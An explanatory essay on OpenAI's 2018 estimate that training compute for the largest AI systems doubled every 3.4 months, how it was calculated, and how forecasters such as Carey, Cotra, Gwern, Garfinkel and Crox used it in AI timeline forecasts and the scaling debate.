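# The 3.4-month compute doubling in AI forecasting and the scaling debate

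## What OpenAI measured in 2018

The 3.4-month compute doubling is an estimate of how fast the computation behind the largest AI systems grew after 2012. It comes from *AI and compute*, a blog post that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published on 16 May 2018. They fitted a line to fifteen well-known systems and reported more than 300,000-fold growth in a little over five years. Some forecasters then used the figure to estimate when human-level AI might become affordable, and others cited it as a sign that such AI was near. Both uses depend on what Amodei and Hernandez counted, which was narrower than the headline suggests.

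### The units

These systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training a network means repeatedly running examples through it and adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication, and "compute" here means the total number of these operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and each addition or multiplication counts as one. FLOP/s is instead a unit of speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second.

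Because the totals are enormous, Amodei and Hernandez measured them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. They compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time.

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. A doubling time of two years means growth of about 41% a year, while 3.4 months means about 11.5-fold growth a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that compute for leading language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020. Small differences in doubling time add up to large ones over several years. In five years, a quantity grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, but only about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months.

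### What went on the chart

Amodei and Hernandez named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. They studied compute because it is by far the easiest to quantify. They measured the compute used to train a single model, which they thought was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. They decided against using the speed of a single chip. They also decided against the capacity of the biggest data centre, because there were limits on how many chips could usefully work on one model at a time.

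To get on the chart, a system had to be relatively well known and to have used a lot of compute for its time, and its creators had to have disclosed enough for an estimate. Because only systems that used a lot of compute qualified, the line describes the largest experiments, and the typical experiment could have used far less. In an appendix, OpenAI listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was "Attention Is All You Need", the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Training its model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what the largest system on the chart used a few months later. The first generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, took less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

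OpenAI tried to count the operations actually performed, not the theoretical peak of the hardware. It counted every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and ignored ensembles, in which several networks pool their answers. It sometimes defined a "single model" a little loosely. For neural architecture search, which trains many candidate networks to find a good design, it counted all 12,800 candidates.

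### Two ways to estimate a training run

Few papers at the time reported their compute, so Amodei and Hernandez had to estimate it, using two methods. AlexNet illustrates both. This image-recognition network won the ImageNet contest in September 2012 and marks the start of the trend.

The first method counts operations from the design of the network. Passing one image forward through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs. Each pair is two operations, which gives a factor of 2. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each number and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the total per image is three times the forward cost. The training set had 1.2 million images and the network went through it 90 times:

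1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

(The rounded inputs, multiplied out, give slightly more than the printed answer.)

The second method needs no knowledge of the network's design. AlexNet's creators reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most researchers use for neural networks. Each had a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely run at their peak, since they spend part of the time waiting for data, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that GPUs achieved about a third of it:

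2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two answers differ by about 7%. Amodei and Hernandez counted operations for most of the papers and relied on chip time for what they called a significant minority. Where they could, they did both, and in most cases they also checked with the people who had built the system. They aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3. The worked examples agree rather better than that:

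| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural architecture search | Network design | 22 | 31 |

Some of the estimates are less certain than the table implies. The printed inputs for Seq2Seq multiply out to about 0.13 petaflop/s-days, not 0.085, though this is still within the stated margin. The estimate for Google's neural machine translation system depends on a bigger guess. The production version had used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the version in the paper, but had gone through it once instead of ten times. That implies 10 to 100 times the compute, and OpenAI used the geometric mean, about 32. Without that multiplier, the estimate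 would have been about 2.5 petaflop/s-days instead of 79.

Both methods are still in use and now have legal consequences. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models describe a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach to estimating training compute. According to the trade news site PPC Land, companies may use either approach, but their estimates must be accurate to within 30%. Companies know their own hardware and networks, so they can reasonably meet this standard, which outsiders relying on papers in 2018 could not.

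### From fifteen systems to 3.4 months

The trend's two endpoints alone give a doubling time close to 3.4 months. The later endpoint is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, which the laboratory DeepMind published in October 2017. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts its training at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Dividing by AlexNet's 0.0058 gives a factor of about 320,000, or 18.3 doublings. Those doublings took place over the 61 months from September 2012 to October 2017, or about 3.3 months each.

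The published figure differs slightly because it comes from the slope of the line that best fits all fifteen systems. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original chart's caption, which gives the figure as 3.43 months.

Errors in the compute estimates would have changed the doubling time little. If the figure for AlphaGo Zero was wrong by a factor of three, or about 1.6 doublings out of 18, the doubling time between the two ends of the trend would still lie between 3.1 and 3.7 months. The choice of systems matters more, particularly the compute-intensive Go programs at the end, since there are only 15 data points. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, later assembled 31 systems from the same period and got 3.7 months, close to the original, but with a 95% confidence interval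 of 2.8 to 6.2 months. That range corresponds to annual compute growth of nearly 20-fold to less than four-fold. The 2018 measurement was good evidence of very fast growth, but much less reliable as a rate to compound over a decade.

The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, not the 3.4 that became famous. The text that AI Impacts copied the next day compares 3.5 months with 18 months for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*, a news report from the same day, gives the same two figures. OpenAI later changed them to 3.4 months and two years, so the 3.5 and 3.4 months cited in the literature are the same estimate. The revision lowered the growth that Moore's law would have delivered since 2012 from 12-fold to 7-fold but kept the 300,000-fold figure for AI compute.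 Most of the change in the contrast therefore came from the longer doubling time for Moore's law. Carey's analysis of July 2018 uses 3.5 months. By November 2019 the press was quoting 3.4, as in an *MIT Technology Review* article by Karen Hao that Low (2019) reposted in *Why Computing Power To Train AI Is Growing Faster Than Ever*.

### More chips and more money

Compute per model can grow because chips improve, or because developers use more chips or run them for longer. Amodei and Hernandez attributed some of the growth to better chips, including Google's specialised tensor processing units (TPUs), but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

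OpenAI's worked examples support this. AlexNet trained on two chips for five and a half days, while the neural architecture search experiment ran on 800 chips for 28 days. The experiment used about 5,400 times as much compute by the chip-time method: 400 times as many chips, about five times as many days, and chips only 2.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's history of the period shows the same pattern. Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results on the chart used one to eight GPUs, because few groups had the infrastructure to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, the large experiments used 10 to 100, and researchers ran into diminishing returns from the standard technique of splitting training examples among chips. In 2016 and 2017, several methods let researchers use more chips at once, at least for some applications. Researchers learned to train with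 much larger batches of examples, and architecture search and self-play both generate a lot of work that many chips can share. Faster connections between chips also helped.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in comments collected by Synced that technologists use whatever machines they can get, so the chart showed only that researchers had access to more resources. His explanation of the rise is close to Amodei and Hernandez's own. It matters for anyone extending the line, because growth that comes from buying more chips lasts only while budgets grow. Those budgets started low, as Amodei and Hernandez believed that the largest runs of the day used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy.

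### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all of OpenAI, extended the data back to 1959. They added ten papers, according to Sevilla and colleagues, beginning with the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network. Where possible they rebuilt the old models in software and counted the operations directly. Many of the papers omitted hardware details, and the team aimed only to estimate these older figures to within a factor of ten.

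They found that compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. A tenfold error is large for one system, but it barely changes the slope of a trend that covers 53 years and about 26 doublings. Sevilla and colleagues also found this speedup in a larger collection of systems, with a doubling time of about 21 months before 2010.

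During the slow era, which lasted half a century, researchers trained their models on about as much compute as they could get from improving hardware at roughly constant spending. The booms and busts in AI funding, including the slumps known as AI winters, hardly show in the data. The team counted only systems that learn, which leaves out the hand-written expert systems that attracted much of the money. The team thought the trend probably reflected both the limits on how much compute a project could use and how much people were willing to spend, but said the data alone could not settle this. They concluded that governments should consider giving academic AI researchers more money, since some kinds of research were becoming too expensive for them.

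### What the authors said about the future

Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for several more years, given enough economic incentive. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and researchers could in principle combine the new methods of parallel training and multiply their gains. Companies could also train on much larger fleets of chips, either by buying more or by repurposing those they used to run finished models. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits were far off. They expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency.

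The authors concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but also that "[p]ast trends are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue" or what will happen while it does. They were warning against ruling out continued growth, which is a much weaker claim than predicting it. They needed only this warning, not a forecast, for their precautionary argument that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability justified starting work on safety and malicious use immediately.

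Later users of the figure often kept the first half and dropped the second. OpenAI itself was an early example. Carey records that within two months of the post, Greg Brockman told a US House committee, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", on proven hardware and without any breakthroughs. That would have meant another increase of about 200,000-fold, and Carey called the prediction bold. In the 2019 addendum, Brockman and his three co-authors wrote that they were "very uncertain" about the future of compute.

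## How forecasters turned compute growth into dates

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster needs a limit that growth will hit or a target it will reach. Eight weeks after OpenAI's post, Carey used both, working out when the largest training run would become unaffordable and how much compute it would use by then. Two years later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a much larger model on the same comparison between the compute AI might need and the compute someone could pay for. It became the best-known forecast of its kind, but the 3.4-month trend plays only a small part in it.

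### When the money runs out

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said the hardware behind it cost as much as $35 million, though DeepMind also used those machines for other projects. At Google's public rental rates, the final run alone would also have cost $35 million, but Carey guessed Google's own costs were a tenth of that. He therefore estimated about $3 million for the final run, and up to $10 million including the experiments that led to it.

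Carey then needed the rate at which this cost was rising. Compute for the largest runs grew tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of computation fell tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend and every 12 years on the recent one. Falling prices offset some of the growth, so the second rate comes off the first:

1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95 factors of ten a year, or a tenfold rise in cost every 1.05 years

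1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78 factors of ten a year, or a tenfold rise in cost every 1.28 years

Carey's published figures are 1.1 and 1.4 years, because a footnote treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. Correcting this small error would make Carey's dates, given below, three to ten months earlier.

Carey set the cost ceiling for a company at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. Costs would rise from $10 million to that level in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Costs would reach that level in 5 to 6 years. Carey arrived at the often-quoted limit of ten years only by also assuming that new hardware would make computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual price decline.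 All of these were upper bounds, and Carey noted that the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected.

The company ceiling now looks low, because the research budgets of 2017 were a poor guide to how much money AI developers would be able to raise. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. That figure covers all of the company's computing, so it isn't evidence of a $20 billion training run.

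### Eighteen years of a simulated brain

Carey's second calculation compared the trend with the human brain. Suppose an AI learned as efficiently as a person, with similar data and similar built-in knowledge, and had enough compute to simulate a brain for the eighteen years of a childhood. It should then be able to solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old. Estimates of the speed needed to simulate a brain ran from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18:

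10^18 FLOP/s × 18 years ≈ 7 million petaflop/s-days ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

AlphaGo Zero had already passed the milestone on the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power. On the median estimate, the largest training run would have to grow about 3,500-fold, which would take just under 3.5 years at the 2018 rate. On the highest estimate, funding would run out before any run reached the milestone.

The median milestone is barely within the company ceiling. If prices followed the slower recent trend, $20 billion would buy about 7.3 million petaflop/s-days by the time costs reached that level, and the milestone requires 6.6 million. Carey's figure was 13 million because of the error in the footnote, which made the margin look larger than it was.

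The trend would have reached the median milestone around the start of 2022, but the largest runs came near it only in 2025. Outside researchers estimate that Grok 4, which xAI released that July, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The growth therefore took seven years instead of 3.5 and still fell slightly short. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, did not reach the milestone either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that it would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but it used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

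Carey did not claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, would arrive with the milestone. The milestone depended heavily on the assumption that AI would learn as efficiently as a human, and AlphaGo Zero had needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, or some 300 years of play at an hour a game. The trend would need another 14 months to reach enough compute to simulate a brain for that long. A third milestone, simulating the evolution of nervous systems, required at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days and was decades away. Carey guessed that AGI would be easier than that, but could not say whether it would come before or after the 300-year milestone. Readers could also ask whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thought AGI was further away than that should expect it to take more than six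 years.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) turned such milestones into probabilities. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained that her method specifically forecasts when someone could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if many copies of it were put to work.

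Nobody knows how much compute such a model needs, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight. The table combines figures from her report with Epoch AI's summary of it.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network | A network of roughly brain-like processing power, built and trained as in 2020 | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% |
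| Genome | The same processing power, but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all of these are too low.

The neural network estimates of training compute are the product of three quantities. The first is the computation the model uses per second of human-speed experience. Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and that a transformative model would need ten times as much. The second is the number of training examples, which depends on the size of the network, and she put that at about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The third is the horizon, which is how much experience the model must go through before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the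 next word, but years for learning to do research. Cotra considered anything from one second to a billion seconds plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra's lifetime anchor is almost the same as Carey's median milestone, though she calculated it differently. Her estimate of the brain's speed is 1,000 times lower than the one Carey used, which makes a lifetime only 10^24 FLOP, but she then multiplied by about 1,000 because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

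But she gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. If it were right, a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion would already have a good chance of producing transformative AI. Several companies could afford such a run in 2020, and none had done one. This argument from market behaviour is weaker than it looks, since companies may not have known that the investment would pay. Giving the anchor so little weight made the forecast much later, because nearly all the remaining weight sits at 10^31 FLOP or more, at least 10,000 times higher than this anchor's estimate.

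### What Cotra took from the 2018 trend

The other half of the model estimates what developers can afford. As *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out, it multiplies three factors:

effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020

Each factor grows exponentially at first and then levels off. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

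Cotra's forecast uses OpenAI's trend only to check its assumption about spending. AlphaStar, the most expensive published run at the time, had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her as saying this was "consistent with what I understand of the recent pace of spending scaleup" and notes that she also thought it consistent with the resources of companies such as Google. Hadshar traces that recent pace to OpenAI's 2018 post. Cotra's six-month doubling is slower than the growth OpenAI's trend implied. On Carey's corrected figures, the cost of the largest runs was doubling every four to five months.

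On Cotra's path, spending grows 1,000-fold in five years, while compute grows about 200,000-fold on OpenAI's 2018 trend. Part of the gap arises because one figure counts dollars and the other counts operations. At Cotra's rate of price decline, a dollar would buy four times as much compute by 2025, so her path implies about 4,000-fold more compute, or a doubling every five months. That is still about a fiftieth of the growth on OpenAI's trend.

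Cotra assumed much slower growth after 2025. Large technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, were worth about ten times that, and might borrow up to half their value for a project that promised transformative AI. She concluded that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions on such a project. She allowed $100 billion for the final run, because the money would also have to cover staff, data and smaller experiments. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, make the same point about today's developers, who also use compute to generate training data and to train models they never release.

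Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years doubles every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to "about two years". Her spreadsheet uses 2.5 years, apparently because growth slows further as spending approaches its cap, and both figures appear in summaries of the report. The cap is 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she derived, like Carey, from the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Spending would have reached the cap in 2023 or 2024 on the 2018 trend, but reaches it some time after 2040 on Cotra's path.

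Combining the two halves, Cotra estimated a probability of about 8% that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She released the report for comment in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its estimates were "very much in flux".

### How the inputs fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks. The participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Some of the questions were close to the inputs of Cotra's model, and Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into it.

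| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (image recognition only) |
| Compute affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

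The slower growth in spending accounts for more of the forty-year difference than any other input. One team of forecasters cited Carey's article to defend its low figure, arguing that the trend led to a $200 billion run by 2023 or 2024, which nobody could afford. According to another comment, the trend required a run of at least $200 million by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Both were right that the 2018 trend could not continue, but spending could still grow fast while falling behind it. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date had passed the $35 million that the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024.

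Cotra's $1 billion forecast, which required costs to grow fourfold a year, was also too high, but by much less. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that costs had grown about threefold a year up to July 2022. Epoch AI's later analysis of frontier models found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the first billion-dollar training run would come by 2027.

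She was also too pessimistic about how much compute a dollar would buy. In August 2022 she noted that newer chips offered two to three times as much compute per dollar as the one she had used, that big companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and that developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections meant a dollar would buy 6 to 14 times as much compute as she had estimated. The two errors largely cancelled out. Her 2020 path implied a run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. In the same update she lowered her odds of a billion-dollar run by 2025 because technology stocks had fallen, but she still moved her median date from 2050 to 2040.

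The forecast badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a scorecard that John Crox had published in 2025. Crox had compared Epoch AI's data with the inputs to a successor model by Tom Davidson, which adds the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Raw compute grew 3.6-fold a year (the same number by coincidence), while they had expected about 2.8-fold. Algorithms improved threefold a year, while they had assumed 1.3-fold.

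The expected totals are rough, since they pool two models and do not fit Cotra's own path to 2025, on which spending alone would have quadrupled every year. But she clearly underestimated algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Tom Brown and Danny Hernandez, the co-author of OpenAI's compute post. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. A threefold annual gain means halving every seven or eight months, so even the 16-month figure would have been too slow. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's performance had become easy to match and most of the simple savings had already been made, while work at the frontier still had plenty of room to improve.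 Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

Some critics saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had put her effort into the wrong things and that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute instead of ranges. The anchors drew most of the ridicule but mattered less. According to Alexander, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

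Davidson's model originally gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, and Crox got 2030 by running it with Epoch AI's figures. The new date is also a forecast, so it cannot prove that Cotra's date of 2050 was too late, but it shows how much the result depended on the inputs Crox replaced. Cotra's date looks late by this measure even though raw compute grew far more slowly than OpenAI's 2018 trend. Effective compute growth of 10.7-fold a year is close to OpenAI's 2018 rate, but OpenAI was counting raw operations. Extending OpenAI's trend and adding the actual gains from algorithms would have given effective compute growth of about 35-fold a year.

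## What the trend shows about scaling

Carey and Cotra both had to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. A looser argument for rapid progress does without that estimate:

1. The compute behind the largest training runs is growing very fast.
2. More compute reliably produces more capable systems.
3. So much more capable systems are near.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, argued along these lines within six weeks of the 2018 post. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, written for a House hearing in June 2018, cites the compute figures under the heading "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected". Brockman wrote that data and compute were quickly becoming less of a bottleneck. OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI hardware, most of them with proven technologies that needed no breakthrough in quantum or optical computing. Brockman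 expected breakthrough results to keep coming at the same pace or faster as this hardware reached the market.

Brockman was more careful in the written testimony than in the sentence Carey quoted, which expected the trend to last another five years. In writing, Brockman expected the trend to continue but gave no end date, and promised only "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years. Such increases could be much smaller than 11-fold. Brockman also wrote that OpenAI did not know whether the coming compute would be enough for AGI or the field would have to wait for another breakthrough.

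OpenAI's trend shows only that compute was growing. The chart plots compute against date and has no measure of capability. Adding one would be hard because the systems do such different things. AlphaGo Zero used about 320,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, but it plays Go and AlexNet labels photographs. As evidence that compute produces capability, Brockman listed results from the same years, such as the rise in accuracy on a standard image test from 75% in 2011 to about 98% in 2017. But algorithms and datasets also improved in those years, and the list doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

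### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

Better evidence came in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of the same basic design at many sizes, which let them separate the effect of scale from the effect of new ideas. They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, loss fell as a power of compute:

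loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, or 20 doublings. Even at OpenAI's 2018 rate, that would take more than five and a half years. The law therefore supports the word "reliably" in the argument, but whether progress would be rapid depends on how much a lower loss improves a model's abilities.

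Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that scaling greatly improves what models can do. Gwern wrote it in response to GPT-3, which had stayed on the predicted curve at a much larger scale than earlier models. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern argues that a network learns easy patterns such as spelling first, and can then improve only by learning harder things, such as logic and how the world works. These later gains barely change the average prediction error. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference.

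Gwern used this to defend a strong form of the scaling hypothesis: once researchers have a design that scales, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour by training larger networks on more data. Gwern mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was only about a quarter. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because if a drop of a quarter was enough to produce such different behaviour, small reductions in loss matter even more than Gwern thought.

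The essay hardly relies on the 2018 trend. Gwern added GPT-3 to OpenAI's chart to show how little compute it had needed, and therefore that developers could afford far larger models. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. For timing, Gwern relied mainly on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that computers able to rival a human would become cheap in the 2020s.

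Gwern projects the 3.4-month doubling forward only in a footnote. He guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's, and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute as GPT-3 used. The trend would reach that amount, about 7 × 10^29 FLOP, in 2027. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and said such predictions were a good reason to expect the trend to break down.

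The scaling law predicts loss, but Gwern admitted knowing of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Forecasters still had to guess when AI would be able to do a particular job.

### Garfinkel's opposite reading

Even someone who accepts that compute produces capability can take the 2018 figure as bad news. Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued this in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for AI Impacts revised in February 2019. He noted that people already had a view of how much AI had improved since 2012. If they then learned that compute had grown much faster than they thought, the same improvement had taken far more compute, so they must have overestimated what each increase in compute achieved.

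They must also have overestimated how long the growth could last, since faster growth reaches Carey's cost ceiling sooner. If compute was one of the main drivers of progress, as OpenAI supposed, progress should slow fairly soon, and people will probably be disappointed by how far AI has come by then.

Garfinkel thought of this as something like the default interpretation, so anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed to give a reason. He thought so because researchers in other fields usually treat rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for instance, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while progress in developing new drugs has held steady.

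In a footnote, Garfinkel considers whether the brain might set a compute threshold for AI. To argue this, forecasters would first have to estimate the minimum compute needed to match the brain, without relying on the returns to compute so far. They would then have to show that this much compute will be available before growth stops, and that having it would be nearly enough to train systems that can do much of what people do. If all three steps work, disappointing returns below the threshold matter little, and faster growth in compute means reaching it sooner. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing at once. He added that OpenAI's data might move the threshold from ten years away to five, but should not by itself make near-term AGI much more likely.

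### Crox's defence

John Crox, who later compiled the scorecard of Cotra's inputs, defended the threshold argument in March 2019. Crox's *On AI and Compute* (2019) reduces the dispute to a rough equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

OpenAI had shown that compute was higher than people thought, so the estimate of either capability or the contribution of algorithms had to change. Crox's first reaction was to raise the estimate of capability, whereas Garfinkel lowered the estimate for algorithms. Crox conceded that Garfinkel's adjustment was probably the right default, but thought capability was hard enough to observe that there was some room to raise the estimate.

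Crox then argued that the brain threshold was closer than Carey's median suggested, because many of the estimates Carey used were for simulating a physical brain in detail rather than for matching the useful computation it does. Crox preferred about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of Carey's median. That puts eighteen years of brain activity at roughly 10^25 FLOP and Carey's 300-year milestone at roughly 10^26. Crox thought human-level AI would need an amount of compute in this range, and expected a training run at the lower end within five years even if growth slowed. After that, Crox expected better algorithms to be the missing ingredient.

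Crox also argued that the returns so far might be a poor guide to later ones. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, had about as many neurons as a blackbird, so gains could become much more impressive as systems approached human scale. A commenter replied that blackbirds were far more impressive than AlphaZero because they cope with the real world, don't need millions of practice games and seem to have common sense. Crox agreed that a blackbird would be preferable, but argued that training resembles evolution more than it resembles an animal's life. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On AI and Compute* used a similar analogy to criticize the milestones, arguing that eighteen years of brain activity leaves out much of the work. Evolution also had to search for a good network design, and that search often takes more compute than the final training run.

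The most useful exchange in the comments identified what the two sides disagreed about. A commenter asked whether Crox would agree with Garfinkel if there were a measure of capability on which everyone knew where human-level AI lay. Crox said yes, provided that people had already known roughly where AI stood on it and how fast it was advancing. The commenter replied that some forecasters do extrapolate from their impressions of progress, and that those who had not known about the growth in compute should now lengthen their timelines. The same growth should lead forecasters who start from the brain's compute to shorten theirs.

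### How much of the progress came from compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides something close to the measure that Crox lacked. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The scale meets only part of the condition in the comments, because nobody knows what score would count as human-level.

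The scale makes it possible to divide progress between compute and algorithms. Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year:

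e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability was therefore falling about sixfold a year. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which algorithms account for about 0.3. The remaining 0.25 implies compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's fivefold estimate for language models.

This estimate is rough, mostly because k is so uncertain. The sixfold figure could be anywhere from one to 50, and algorithms could have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Compute could therefore have accounted for most of the progress, if algorithms contributed 0.1 units a year, or almost none of it, if they contributed 0.5.

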